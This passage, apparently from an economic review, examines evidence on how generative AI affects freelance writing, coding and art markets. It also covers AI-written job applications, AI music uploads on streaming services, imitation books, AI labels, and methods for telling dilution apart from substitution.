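Posts for some kinds of writing fell much more, by 59 percent for "About Us" pages and 52 percent for real estate writing. Posts for translation between Western European languages fell by 23 percent. The decline was also concentrated in short jobs, which clients can hand to ChatGPT much more easily than several months of work. Substitutable jobs of up to three weeks fell by about 25 percent, while those of 18 weeks or more fell by only about 6 percent, which is too little to distinguish from no change.

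Those studies end in 2023, when the models were far weaker than they are now. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, extend the record on Upwork to June 2026. They work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both have a commercial interest in the subject. Content-writing posts fell more than twice as fast as Upwork posts overall between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2025. Over the following year, content writing lost almost another third of its share:

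| Type of work | Share of posts, first half of 2025 | Share of posts, first half of 2026 | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 1.84% | 1.27% | −31% |
| Professional and business writing | 0.51% | 0.41% | −20% |
| Art and illustration | 1.24% | 1.10% | −11% |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.61% | 10.47% | −1% |
| Video and animation | 8.60% | 9.98% | +16% |

A field can keep a steady share of posts and still lose work if the whole platform shrinks, and Chin and colleagues don't give the number of posts. They found that fields with a lot of ChatGPT use relative to freelance work tended to lose share from 2023 to 2025. But 20 of the 63 fields didn't fit that pattern, so replacement by ChatGPT can't be the only reason shares changed.

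### More bids per job, but fewer bids

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, counted bids as well as jobs, using 1.6 million jobs posted between September 2021 and August 2023. They don't name their platform either, but it may well be the one that Demirci and colleagues studied. The two studies cover nearly the same period and found nearly the same number of different skill tags (2,719 and 2,712). If so, they don't independently confirm each other.

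The researchers divided the jobs into 1,082 small markets by skill and compared those closest to what language models can do with the rest. They read their logarithmic estimates directly as percentages, which overstates the declines. This table converts the estimates properly and applies them to a market with 100 jobs and 1,000 bids. It assumes that every job leads to one hire:

| Markets exposed to AI | Jobs | Bids | Bids per job | Chance that a bid wins |
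|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before ChatGPT | 100 | 1,000 | 10.0 | 10.0% |
| After, all exposed markets | 80 | 845 | 10.5 | 9.5% |
| After, programming | 82 | 918 | 11.2 | 8.9% |
| After, everything else | 79 | 787 | 10.0 | 10.0% |

Liu and colleagues also estimated bids per job directly and found a larger increase in exposed markets, about 15 percent. That would reduce the chance of winning to 8.7 percent. A freelancer who sends 20 bids a month would then win between 1.7 and 1.9 jobs instead of two. Real chances are lower in every case because many posts never lead to a hire. In Demirci and colleagues' data, clients awarded as few as a quarter of posted jobs.

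Competition for each job increased even though freelancers sent fewer bids, because the number of jobs fell faster. A rise in bids per job therefore doesn't by itself show dilution. Outside programming, bids fell about as much as jobs, so the loss there looks like substitution.

Programming jobs fell by about as much as jobs elsewhere, but bids for them fell by only 8 percent. Liu and colleagues found no unusual increase in newly registered freelancers, but existing freelancers were sending a larger share of their bids to programming jobs. ChatGPT probably helped some of them attempt work they couldn't have done before, which would have put more pressure on people who were already programmers.

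A study described by Knowledge at Wharton shows a clearer case of dilution. Freelancers who had been active before ChatGPT sent 51 to 62 percent fewer bids afterward, although total contracts and earnings on the platform held steady. Copywriters and translators often moved to entirely different kinds of work. Demand fell less in software development and data analysis, but many more freelancers bid for that work.

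### What individual freelancers lost

*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) tracked the work histories of about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. After ChatGPT's release, writers, editors and proofreaders got 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2 percent less than freelancers in less exposed fields. Designers and illustrators had almost the same losses after image generators arrived, at 2.1 percent for jobs and 5.2 percent for earnings. The study measures only the combined effect of the three channels on jobs and pay, so it can't show how much each contributed.

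The 2 percent loss is much smaller than the 30 percent fall in writing posts, partly because the researchers averaged a logarithm-like measure over everyone, including the many freelancers who get no job in a typical month and so have none to lose. The effect looks larger in their other estimates. A writer's chance of getting any job in a month fell by about 10 percent, and writers who did find work got 4.7 percent fewer jobs. Together, these give a loss of roughly 14 percent (0.90 × 0.953 = 0.86). Even that may be too low, because the data include only profiles still active in April 2023, and some writers had presumably given up by then.

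Liu and colleagues studied freelancers who had earned money before ChatGPT was released and had bid only in exposed markets. These freelancers' monthly income fell by 11 or 12 percent relative to freelancers in unexposed markets. Those who stayed in exposed fields without moving toward programming lost about a fifth of their income, while those who did move avoided the loss. But the freelancers who moved were more often highly rated, so they might have done better even without moving.

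### Why experience didn't protect people

Hui and colleagues found no sign that established freelancers were safer, although earlier research suggested that shocks to a market usually threaten its best workers less. The damage was no smaller for freelancers with high past earnings, a good success rate or a "Top Rated" badge. The most successful freelancers may even have lost more, though many of the differences were not statistically significant.

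The researchers suggest several reasons why top freelancers lost more work. AI may help weaker freelancers most and so narrow the gap in quality. Top freelancers also kept their prices high after a cheap alternative appeared, and they may have been doing jobs that AI could replace more easily. Freelancers who rarely win jobs also have fewer to lose, which could explain part of the difference.

Teutloff and colleagues also found that in fields where AI can replace freelancers, posts asking for experienced people fell by about 26 percent, compared with 17 percent for posts open to novices. But in fields where AI speeds up experts and can't replace them, such as web development, posts for novices fell by about 15 percent, while demand for experienced people hardly changed.

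Experience was more useful for changing fields. Highly rated freelancers in exposed markets raised the share of programming in the jobs they bid on by 7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for everyone else. A good reputation seems to have helped people get into better-paid work, though it didn't bring back the copywriting jobs.

### Do prices fall when work gets faster?

Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 freelancers in Bangladesh between May and August 2025 for *Using the Tool That Replaces You*. Twenty-one used generative AI in their own work, and 13 of those also said it was replacing freelance work. One man said the freelancers he knew had an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than $5, but that people now charged $1 to $3. A woman who does social media marketing said clients offered her less and told her, "I can do this with AI, too."

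A lower price doesn't always mean lower hourly pay. A designer who charges $20 for a logo that takes four hours earns $5 an hour. If AI cuts the time to one hour and the price drops to $8, the designer earns $8 an hour but needs two and a half times as many orders to make the same total.

Only three of the 30 people described pressure on prices, so the interviews show how it can happen but not how often it does. The man who mentioned logos blamed inexperienced freelancers first, then AI and design template sites such as Canva, so some of the fall in prices he described is due to ordinary competition.

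Platform data on prices are hard to interpret. Demirci and colleagues found that the remaining jobs in exposed fields were more complex and offered higher pay. This could be because the lowest-paying jobs disappeared, which would raise the average even if pay for the other jobs stayed the same. Liu and colleagues' estimates imply that the total value of completed contracts fell by 27 percent, while the number of posted jobs fell by 20 percent. Contract value per posted job therefore fell by about 9 percent, either because jobs paid less or because fewer posts led to a hire.

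The most encouraging evidence for artists comes from China. In October 2022, hackers stole the NovelAI model, the same anime image generator that disrupted Pixiv, and released it for free. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) studied 197,068 orders placed from January 2022 to February 2023 on Mihuashi, a Chinese site where customers commission art. It compared orders for *tachie*, full-body drawings of anime characters, with orders for wallpapers.

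They report that prices fell by 64 percent, orders rose by 121 percent and revenue rose by 56 percent, again reading logarithmic estimates as percentages. Here are the converted figures:

| Change relative to wallpapers | All *tachie* orders | Personal orders | Commercial orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price | −47% | −63% | −9% |
| Number of orders | +235% | +1,816% | +48% |
| Revenue | +76% | +613% | +34% |

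The market grew, mostly through cheap personal orders. Much of the fall in price could therefore come from another change in the mix of orders, in which fans began ordering simple pictures while the price of a given kind of drawing changed much less. Commercial prices fell only a little, which fits this explanation. The prices are also the minimum of each customer's stated budget, not what the artist received.

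Artists who had joined before the leak completed 97 percent of the orders after it, so newcomers with AI tools didn't take over the market. Compared with the wallpaper market, these artists completed more than three times as many *tachie* orders for just under twice the revenue. They earned more per hour only if each order took less time, which the study didn't measure.

The result also depends on comparing character drawings with only one other category, wallpapers. If the site had promoted character drawings that autumn, the extra orders would look like an effect of AI. The leak may also have affected wallpapers, since an anime image generator can make those too. The data end less than five months after the leak, so they don't show whether the new customers kept ordering or began making their own pictures.

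### Was it the end of the pandemic boom?

Demand for remote freelancers surged during the pandemic and then cooled. Plagiarism Today's *Does AI Replace Human Creators?* points out that growth in the AI-exposed jobs Demirci and colleagues studied peaked in October 2021 and turned negative months before ChatGPT came out. Posts in the comparison group also fell, with data entry posts down by roughly a fifth in the average country.

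The comparison accounts for a slump that affects all fields equally, but not for one that hits writing and coding harder. To check for this, Liu and colleagues repeated their analysis as if ChatGPT had come out a year earlier, and found no effect at that date. Hui and colleagues compared writers with themselves in the same months of the previous year and still found losses. The total number of posts was growing on the platform that Teutloff and colleagues studied, so a general slump can't explain the fall in writing there.

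Demirci and colleagues also found that job posts fell most in fields that people often searched for on Google together with "ChatGPT". The end of the pandemic boom wouldn't easily explain that pattern. The evidence of lost work is therefore fairly strong for writing. It is weaker for coding, because technology companies were cutting costs in 2022 and 2023 for reasons that had little to do with ChatGPT.

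Clients could also have moved to a competing platform. This would distort the comparisons only if writing clients were more likely to move than others, and Teutloff and colleagues report that traffic to the platform they studied stayed roughly constant.

*AI's first substitution*, by the payment card and expense software company Ramp, uses its business customers' spending records to track several freelance marketplaces. It found that the marketplaces' share of these customers' spending fell from 0.66 percent in late 2021 to 0.14 percent in the third quarter of 2025. More than half of the businesses that used the marketplaces in 2022 had stopped. Among the businesses that had relied on freelancers most, each $1 cut from freelance spending was accompanied by only 3 cents of new spending on AI.

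Businesses moving from Upwork to Fiverr can't explain these figures, but a client who starts hiring the same freelancer directly would still look like a lost customer. The starting point was also near the height of the boom, and Ramp gives no normal rate at which businesses stop using freelancers, so it is hard to know how many would have left anyway. The 3 cents doesn't show that AI did the same work, because a business can cut its freelance budget and buy AI for separate reasons.

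### Where demand grew

AI has also created freelance work. Teutloff and colleagues found that job posts for building AI chatbots rose by 179 percent after ChatGPT's release, and posts for machine learning work rose by 24 percent. On Upwork, video and animation posts grew by about a third relative to the whole marketplace between early 2023 and late 2025. Chin and colleagues think clients still want people to edit and produce finished videos.

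Chin and colleagues compared Upwork jobs that involve AI with other jobs in the same field and month. Fixed-price budgets were 52 percent higher for the AI jobs, but hourly rates were only about 1.5 percent higher. Freelancers hired by the hour for AI work also worked 41 percent more hours in the first 90 days. The extra money seems to come mainly from larger projects rather than higher pay for the same time.

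According to *The Invisible Hand* (2025), jobs involving generative AI had minimum budgets 1.42 times as high as those of other jobs, but drew 1.88 times as many bids. If every bid had an equal chance, a bid's expected value would be about a quarter lower than for an ordinary job (1.42 ÷ 1.88 = 0.76). A copywriter who loses work on product descriptions also can't easily switch to building chatbots.

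### What creative freelancers report

Surveys can ask about work that platform records miss, such as jobs freelancers find through an agent, a publisher or a regular client. The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* describes an online survey by the Freelance League of Japan, which received 24,991 responses from illustrators, manga artists and other creative workers. Of the respondents, 9.3 percent said they had lost between 10 and 50 percent of their income over the previous year because of generative AI, and 2.7 percent said they had lost more than half. Nearly 89 percent considered AI a threat to their livelihood.

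Artists who lost income said that some clients replaced them with AI, while others demanded lower fees and shorter deadlines, often while requiring them to use AI tools. They did not mention extra bidders competing for the work.

As with the surveys of authors, people chose whether to answer, so the result could be biased despite the large sample. If people who had lost income were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share would be about 6 percent instead of 12. If they were half as likely, it would be about 21 percent. The League also campaigns for rules on AI, which may have attracted respondents who were already worried.

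In the survey, about 3,000 people in Japan said AI had cost them at least a tenth of their income. Like the authors, they may be wrong about the cause, but someone whose client asks for a discount because AI can do the job has good reason to blame AI.

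## Can buyers still find good work and judge its quality?

A flood can hurt buyers in two ways. The first is a failure of *discovery*, where buyers can't find the good work among everything else. The second is a failure of *quality signals*, where they find it but can't tell it from bad work before they pay. A quality signal is anything a buyer uses to judge work in advance, such as a rating, a sales rank, a byline or a freelancer's application letter.

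### Search costs, lemons and signals

Whether buyers can still find good work depends on how much effort a search takes. Suppose one romance novel in five suits a particular reader, a suitable novel gives her $6 of enjoyment beyond its price, and checking each novel takes time worth $1. She needs to check five on average, so she gives up time worth $5 to gain $6 of enjoyment. If AI novels then triple the list and none of them suits her, only one novel in 15 is suitable. The average search now takes time worth $15, and she is better off not looking. But if the site puts all the AI novels at the bottom of its results, she still checks five on average, and the added novels barely affect her search.

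When buyers struggle to judge quality, a market can shrink even if searching is free. The economist George Akerlof explained why in 1970 with the example of "lemons", or bad used cars. Suppose good illustrators do work worth $100 to a client and won't accept less than $50, while bad ones do work worth $20. If clients can't tell them apart and half are bad, a client will pay up to the average value of $60, and the good illustrators stay. If AI raises the share of bad ones to three-quarters, the average falls to $40. The good illustrators then leave, so clients who would have paid them $60 can no longer find them.

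Good sellers therefore want to prove that they are good. In Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signaling, a signal is informative only if it costs weaker candidates more. If a careful application letter adds $5 to expected earnings but takes a capable freelancer $2 worth of effort and an incapable one $8, only the capable one will write it. If AI writes the letter for free, both will send one, and the client can't tell from the letters which freelancer is capable.

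Buyers rely on signals of quality more for some creative products than for others. Someone licensing a stock image can see the whole image before paying. A reader can sample only the opening of a novel before buying it, and a client has to choose a freelancer before the work exists.

### What application letters used to reveal

The best evidence on signals comes from Freelancer.com, which gave researchers its records of application letters, clicks and hires. *Making Talk Cheap*, by the economists Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert, covers about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, with budgets of $30 to $250. The jobs drew 2.7 million applications, each with a price and a short letter.

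Galdin and Silbert had a language model score the letters from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely they engaged with the job. A letter nearly identical to another by the same freelancer got no credit for tailoring. Before ChatGPT, a letter scoring one standard deviation higher helped applicants as much as lowering their bid by about $26, when the average bid was $149.

A tailored letter mostly showed clients that the freelancer had made an effort. Applicants spent an average of about a minute and a half reading the job post and applying. When the same applicant spent longer, the letter scored higher. Among those hired, freelancers who had spent longer on the application were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. The letter's value as a signal therefore depended on a very small difference in effort, which AI could easily remove.

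### What changed once AI wrote the letters

In April 2023 Freelancer.com gave members on its more expensive plans a button that writes the letter for them. Letters written this way scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for letters from before ChatGPT. These are the changes Galdin and Silbert observed in coding jobs, with the two "worth" figures measured from late March 2024 onward:

| | Before ChatGPT | After |
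|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Applications the client considered | about 12 | about 17 |
| A better letter was worth | $26 | $15 |
| A better reputation was worth | $28 | $46 |
| Average winning bid | $113 | $108 |

"Better" means one standard deviation higher, and "worth" means the price cut that would have helped an applicant as much. The researchers used clients' clicks and the order of the list to infer which applications clients had considered.

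Clients considered more applications than before but a smaller share of the total. By these averages, an application's chance of being considered fell from about 41 percent to 27 percent. Its chance of winning fell by 55 percent, almost entirely because there were more applications, since clients filled nearly the same share of jobs. Galdin says in the Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers can receive about 60 applications within a few minutes.

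The letters' scores varied more than before, probably because some people used AI and others didn't, but clients could no longer learn much from the differences. Among letters written with the AI button, those that took longer to write had lower scores, and a high score no longer predicted that the job would end with a five-star rating.

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the same button using 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs over eight months in 2023. They measured tailoring by how many important words a letter shared with the job post. Because only some membership plans included the button, they could also compare freelancers with and without it, before and after the launch.

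Access to the button increased tailoring by 19 percent. Freelancers who already wrote well gained much less, so the gap between good and bad letter writers narrowed. Access also seemed to raise the chance of a callback (a private message from the client) by 5 percent, but that result depends heavily on the assumption that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

Clients began giving tailoring less weight in the first month. Its link with callbacks weakened by 52 percent, and its link with job offers disappeared. Clients who had hired on the platform before discounted tailoring more than inexperienced ones did (51 percent compared with 29 percent). Reputation became a 22 percent stronger predictor of callbacks, but did not become a stronger predictor of offers.

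Freelancers who didn't use the button lost out too. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 36 percent for their letters. Some of them may have used ChatGPT instead, but clients couldn't tell who had used what, so someone who spent ten minutes on a letter got less credit for it.

Editing AI letters may still help freelancers win work. Freelancers submitted more than three-quarters of these letters within a minute of requesting them. When the same freelancer spent about three minutes longer on a letter, the chance of winning the job was 0.29 percentage points higher, a large difference given the average of 0.44 percent. But freelancers probably take more care over jobs that suit them, so the editing may not be the reason they won.

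The two studies cover the same platform and overlapping periods, so their agreement is less persuasive than if they had covered separate markets. They also don't show that AI caused all the extra applications. Cui and colleagues saw no large increase after Freelancer.com added the button, perhaps because the site limits each member's monthly bids. The jobs were mostly in programming and marketing, so the findings may not apply to illustrators, who can show clients a portfolio. A portfolio is better evidence than a letter, although AI can help fill one too.

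### Who gets hired when letters mean nothing?

Neither study could observe how able the hired freelancers were after AI arrived, so Galdin and Silbert simulated it. They estimated each applicant's ability and cost of doing the job from data collected before ChatGPT, then removed the letters from the market and left everything else the same. Clients in the simulation had to choose by price, reputation, country and how soon someone applied.

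In this simulated market, clients hired freelancers in the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. Hiring fell most, by 24 percent, among very able freelancers with high costs, who could no longer show clients why they charged more. The least able freelancers with high costs saw the largest increase, 39 percent, but they were very rarely hired to begin with.

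The reshuffling was large because reputation and the other visible traits explained only about 3 percent of the differences in ability. More capable freelancers also tended to have slightly higher costs, so competition on price worked against them. Average pay fell by 5 percent. Clients were about as well off as before, because lower prices made up for weaker hires, and the total benefit to clients and freelancers fell by only 1 percent.

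In the real market, letters still kept more than half of their value to applicants, $15 out of $26. Winning bids fell by about 5 percent, as in the simulation, but so did the average bid, so clients did not necessarily come to prefer cheaper offers. The lowest bidder won 16 percent of awarded jobs, down from 24 percent, although some drop was likely with twice as many bidders.

The share of jobs that freelancers completed also barely changed in either study, and Cui and colleagues found no change in pay. Completion is a crude measure of quality, and AI may have helped weaker programmers finish jobs they would once have abandoned. But there is no evidence yet that clients ended up with worse freelancers.

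In experiments reported in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026), job candidates and entrepreneurs wrote pitches with and without ChatGPT, and employers and investors tried to judge their expertise. ChatGPT increased the evaluators' errors by 4 to 9 percent and their demand for costlier evidence, such as background checks, by 6 to 9 percent.

Their model explains why the effect can go either way:

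pitch quality = effort + expertise + boost from AI + chance

Suppose an expert's pitch would score 8 without AI and a novice's 4. The gap shrinks from 4 points to 1 if AI adds 1 point for the expert and 4 for the novice, but grows to 7 if those gains are reversed. Overall, ChatGPT helped novices slightly more than experts. Among people from non-English-speaking countries, it helped experts more, and evaluators judged those people more accurately. A skilled illustrator who writes poor English might benefit in the same way.

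### Half of uploads, hardly any listening

Music streaming is a good test of whether buyers can still find good work, because the companies can count both what people upload and what they play. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that the French streaming service receives about 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. These tracks made up more than half of all new uploads on peak days in June 2026, up from about 44 percent that spring, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026). Deezer gave the same figure of 90,000 a day in October, according to Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026).

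Those tracks account for only 1 to 3 percent of streams on Deezer, and the company judged up to 85 percent of these streams fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8 percent across its whole catalogue. If the 85 percent still holds, real listening to AI music makes up between 0.15 and 0.45 percent of all streams.

Fraud is one reason people upload so much unwanted music. They upload songs in bulk and pay for bots to play them (The Next Web, 2026). This works without human listeners, so the number of these uploads is weak evidence of what listeners see.

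Comparing uploads with streams also exaggerates how unpopular AI music is, because uploads are all new while streams include decades of older songs. Most human music attracts few listeners too. Music Business Worldwide's *Music streaming platforms now host quarter of a BILLION tracks* (2026) reports that 73 percent of tracks received fewer than 100 streams in a year and 88 percent received fewer than 1,000.

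Deezer says AI tracks get little listening because it keeps them out of its recommendations. Apple Music neither hides AI tracks nor ranks them lower, according to 爱范儿's *苹果 Apple Music 不想放过任何一首 AI 音乐* (2026), but they get little listening there too. In AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music but nobody is actually listening*, Apple executive Oliver Schusser says that more than a third of the tracks delivered to the service are entirely AI-made but that they get less than 0.5 percent of listening. AppleMagazine, citing Billboard, reports that 65 percent of the AI songs there had never been played.

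Without fraudulent streams, Deezer's figure is close to Apple's, so Deezer's policy is probably not the main reason people play so little AI music. The comparison is rough because it isn't clear how Apple treats fraudulent streams, and Apple's recommendations may favor songs that are already popular.

A few AI tracks reach people who don't realize it. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 57 percent of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In a survey of eight countries, 74 percent of streaming users thought they had none. This contrast could arise even if AI tracks are rare in playlists. If only one saved song in 1,000 is AI-made, someone with 1,000 saved songs has a 63 percent chance of having at least one.

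Most AI ebooks also seem to stay out of buyers' sight because they are unpopular. Buyers still see AI work that people want, such as the AI images that sold well on the stock image marketplace.

### Are new human creators harder to find?

A ranking based on past sales or ratings treats all unknown work alike, so it hides a good first novel that has no readers yet along with unread AI novels. A flood of AI books also increases the number of unknown books that the first novel competes with. Well-known authors depend less on rankings because their readers can search for them by name.

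Freelancer.com provides the clearest sign that newcomers are worse off. The value of a better reputation rose from $28 to $46, and newcomers can't build a reputation until somebody hires them. More newcomers were also competing, with people who had never won a job on the platform sending 21 percent of applications, up from 13 percent. But in Galdin and Silbert's simulation, changes were much smaller between visible groups, such as people with high and low reputations, than between people of high and low ability.

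No comparable measurement exists for books or music. Turnover among bestselling novels by human authors increased, a possible sign of trouble, but the increase had reversed by mid-2026. A proper test would compare how many readers or listeners new human creators reached in their first year before and after the influx of AI works, both in categories with many AI works and in categories with few.

There also appears to be no public evidence that buyers take longer to find a book, return more ebooks or abandon more searches because of AI, though Amazon and the streaming companies could measure all of these. The closest available figure is the increase from 12 to 17 in the applications a client considers, which means more work for clients, but in a different kind of market.

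### Imitation books

Akerlof noted that brand names help buyers avoid low-quality goods, and an author's name also helps readers do this. Ratings offer little protection when a seller uses someone else's name.

In August 2023 the publishing journalist Jane Friedman found about half a dozen books on Amazon under her name that she had not written. She believed they were AI-generated. Amazon first asked whether she had trademarked her name. She hadn't, and the company removed the books only after she publicized the case.

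Some sellers publish books that appear beside a genuine one in search results. When the technology journalist Kara Swisher published a memoir in February 2024, biographies of her that appeared to be AI-made turned up next to it on Amazon. Sellers do much the same with "summaries" and "workbooks" of new books. Some also publish biographies of living people who haven't written a memoir, such as the one Kashmir Hill found of herself.

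A reader who buys an imitation by mistake may think the real author writes badly, which could also reduce the author's later sales. Even one convincing fake can divert buyers from the real book. There appears to be no reliable count of these imitations or of the sales they take. Imitators choose authors whose names people search for, so this harm probably falls more on established writers than on newcomers.

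### Upload caps and private disclosure

In September 2023, a few weeks after Friedman's complaint, Amazon limited self-publishing authors to three new titles a day. The cap is too high to control the total number of new books, because fewer than 3,000 authors uploading three a day could have published all 3.08 million new English-language ebooks that Reimers and Waldfogel counted for 2025.

Releases hardly grew in 2024, the first full year of the cap, but they surged in 2025 under the same rule. The cap may have stopped some extreme bulk uploading, but no comparison group exists to show how many books would have appeared without it.

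Amazon began requiring authors to declare AI-generated text the same month, but readers can't see the declarations, so the rule doesn't directly help them choose books. It could help indirectly if Amazon used the declarations to rank books or find fakes, but the company has published no evidence that the rule has helped in this way.

### Do labels change what people choose?

Music companies are making AI use visible to listeners. Deezer has labeled AI albums since June 2025. Apple will require record labels and distributors to declare any work in which AI created "a material portion" and plans to show listeners a "Made With AI" label before the end of 2026 (Alston, 2026, *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks*). According to Apple's *Measuring Impact*, the company also has software that can identify AI-generated tracks, so anyone who makes a false declaration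 risks being caught.

In the Deezer-Ipsos survey, 80 percent of 9,000 people agreed that companies should label AI music. Listeners would have trouble identifying it themselves, since 97 percent of people in the previous year's survey failed a blind test with two AI songs and one human song. If passing meant classifying all three correctly, they did worse than random guessing, which would succeed one time in eight. They may have assumed that most songs were human.

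Listeners can want AI-generated music labelled without wanting to avoid it. Only 41 percent of streaming users wanted to filter out fully AI-generated music, and 61 percent would listen to it at least once out of curiosity.

Experiments show a similar gap between opinions and choices. *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025) reports an experiment in which about 650 people read the first half of a ChatGPT-generated short story. Half were told that AI wrote it, and the rest that a human did. Those told it was AI-written rated the story as more predictable and less authentic. But both groups were willing to give up about the same amount of money and time to read the ending, even though almost 40 percent of participants said afterward that they would pay less for an AI story. Participants had already read half the story when they made that choice, so a label might matter more to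 someone glancing at a page of unfamiliar covers.

Labels seem to affect judgments of pictures more. Horton, White and Iyengar (2023), in *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, ran six experiments and found that people valued art less when it was labeled as AI-made, even if they couldn't tell it from human art. People also rated human-labeled work as more creative when they saw it next to AI-labeled work. If that carries over to real purchases, labels could help human artists without anyone hiding the AI pictures.

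It is uncertain whether labels and filters for AI work help buyers find good work. AI pictures received a large share of bookmarks on Pixiv despite the site's labels and filter, though nobody knows how many they would have received without them. Labels also describe how someone made a work, which is only a rough guide to whether buyers will like it.

### Certificates and exclusion

Certificates instead mark human work. In January 2025 the Authors Guild, an American writers' organization, launched a "Human Authored" mark for books whose text was written by a person. Minor uses of AI, such as spell-checking, are allowed. Authors declare that a book qualifies and sign a license to use the mark.

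By Spence's reasoning, the declaration is informative only if signing it is harder or riskier for a dishonest author than for an honest one. Signing takes both the same few minutes, so the difference has to come from the risk of being caught and losing the mark or facing legal action. Detection software could raise that risk, but it could also wrongly flag honest authors' work. No study appears to have tested whether the certificate increases sales.

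Streaming companies can also exclude AI tracks from their recommendations. Deezer does this for all the AI music it detects, and 爱范儿 reports that Spotify now does it by default for acts with an "AI persona". In 2026, Deezer is also deleting AI tracks that people use for fraud or that nobody has played for six months, and it plans to add a setting that lets users remove AI music from their search results.

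Excluding AI tracks more clearly protects royalties from fraud than it helps listeners find music, since few people listen to AI tracks on Apple Music either. Deezer already withholds payment for the fraudulent streams it detects, whether or not it recommends the tracks. The search filter may be more useful to people who object to AI music on principle.

Mistakes can harm the musicians affected. Deezer says its detector wrongly flags fewer than one human track in 10,000. If it receives 90,000 human tracks a day, that could mean up to nine false flags daily, or about 3,300 a year. As with mistaken bans at magazines, newcomers are most at risk. A new musician may never find out why the recommendations stopped, because having no listeners is normal for a first release.

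## How can dilution be told apart from substitution and ordinary competition?

How much the average human-written book earns depends on how much readers spend, how much of that goes to human authors, and how many human-written books share it:

revenue per human work = market revenue × human share ÷ number of human works

This is an identity, so it holds whatever caused the changes. Suppose readers spend $100,000 a year on 1,000 novels, all by human authors, so the average novel earns $100. A few years later, spending has risen by 50 percent to $150,000, a fifth of it goes to AI novels, and there are 1,300 human-written novels. The average human-written novel now earns $150,000 × 0.80 ÷ 1,300, or about $92, a fall of 8 percent.

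The growth in human-written novels reduced earnings per human-written novel more than the AI novels did. If human authors had kept the whole market and still published 1,300 novels, each novel would have earned $115. If they had lost a fifth of the market but published only 1,000 novels, each novel would have earned $120. In logarithms, the effects add up exactly, with revenue growth contributing +0.405, the lost share −0.223 and the extra human novels −0.262, for a total of −0.080.

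Even this breakdown doesn't prove what caused the fall, because it doesn't show what would have happened without AI. The same figures are compatible with very different answers:

| If AI novels had never existed | Average human novel would have earned | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Readers would have spent only $120,000, on the same 1,300 novels | $92 | none |
| Readers would have spent $150,000 on the same 1,300 novels | $115 | −20% |
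| The same, but with only 1,100 novels, because AI tools helped human authors publish the other 200 | $136 | −32% |
| The same, but with 1,500 novels, because AI discouraged some authors | $100 | −8% |

In the first row, the AI novels only expanded the market, and the whole 8 percent fall comes from ordinary competition among human authors. In the last row, crowd-out makes the harm look smaller than it is, because the authors who stayed have fewer human rivals. The same effect appears in stock images. Goldberg (2026) estimates that sales of human-made images fell by 28 percent, but sales per new human-made image fell by only about 15 percent because artists uploaded fewer.

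### What each explanation predicts

Average revenue alone is not enough to tell dilution, substitution and ordinary competition apart. In the next table, "substitution" means that buyers make their own AI output, which is the kind of substitution that is easiest to distinguish from dilution. Ordinary competition has two rows because new human rivals and a fall in demand produce different evidence.

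| Explanation | Total sales | Human sales | Prices | Jobs posted | Exposed and unexposed categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution | Flat or up, unless searching puts buyers off | Down | Flat, or down if AI works are cheaper | Flat, but with more bids for each | Human sales fall most where many AI works are on sale |
| Substitution | Down | Down | Down for work AI does well | Down | Human sales fall most where AI does the work well, even if no AI works are on sale |
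| More human rivals | Flat or up | Flat or up in total, down per work | Down | Flat, but with more bids for each | No link with AI |
| Lower demand | Down | Down | Flat or down | Down | No link with AI, except by coincidence |

Total sales help to separate dilution from substitution. They fall when readers stop buying novels because a chatbot writes them stories at home, which is substitution, but not when readers buy an AI novel instead of a human one, which is dilution. Total sales of human-written novels help to separate dilution from competition among a growing number of human authors, who take sales from one another but not from the group.

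Substitution and lower demand look the same in every column of the table except the last. A fall in writing jobs could mean that clients are using ChatGPT or that they have less money to spend. Only a comparison with work that AI does badly can distinguish the two.

Prices are the least useful evidence. The stock image marketplace charged the same for every picture throughout, and Amazon sets the size of the Kindle Unlimited fund, so neither price could respond freely to AI. In practice, dilution, substitution and ordinary competition also overlap. Total sales could stay flat because dilution left them unchanged or because substitution cancelled out a boom.

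### Four ways to find a comparison

The cleanest comparison uses a rule that allows AI works in some markets and bans them from others. Buyers in every market can use a chatbot or image generator themselves, but AI works are on sale only in the open markets, so a difference between the two groups of markets is more likely to be due to dilution. The comparison is less reliable if the images buyers generate themselves are more useful in the open markets, as they probably were in the stock image study.

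Researchers can also use the timing of a model's sudden release. Few freelancers had prepared for ChatGPT, so a sudden change in freelance job posts in December 2022 is hard to explain by gradual changes in taste. But a release lets sellers flood a market and buyers make their own work at the same time, so timing alone can't separate dilution from substitution.

Comparing sites with different rules on AI images before and after the release of a new image generator would work better. Suppose two similar stock image sites sell human-made pictures, and only one also accepts AI images. After the release, sales of human-made pictures fall by 10 percent on the site that bars AI images and by 25 percent on the site that accepts them. Buyers generating their own pictures would explain about 10 percentage points of the larger fall, and the AI images for sale on that site would explain the other 15.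 The comparison would fail if buyers moved from one site to the other.

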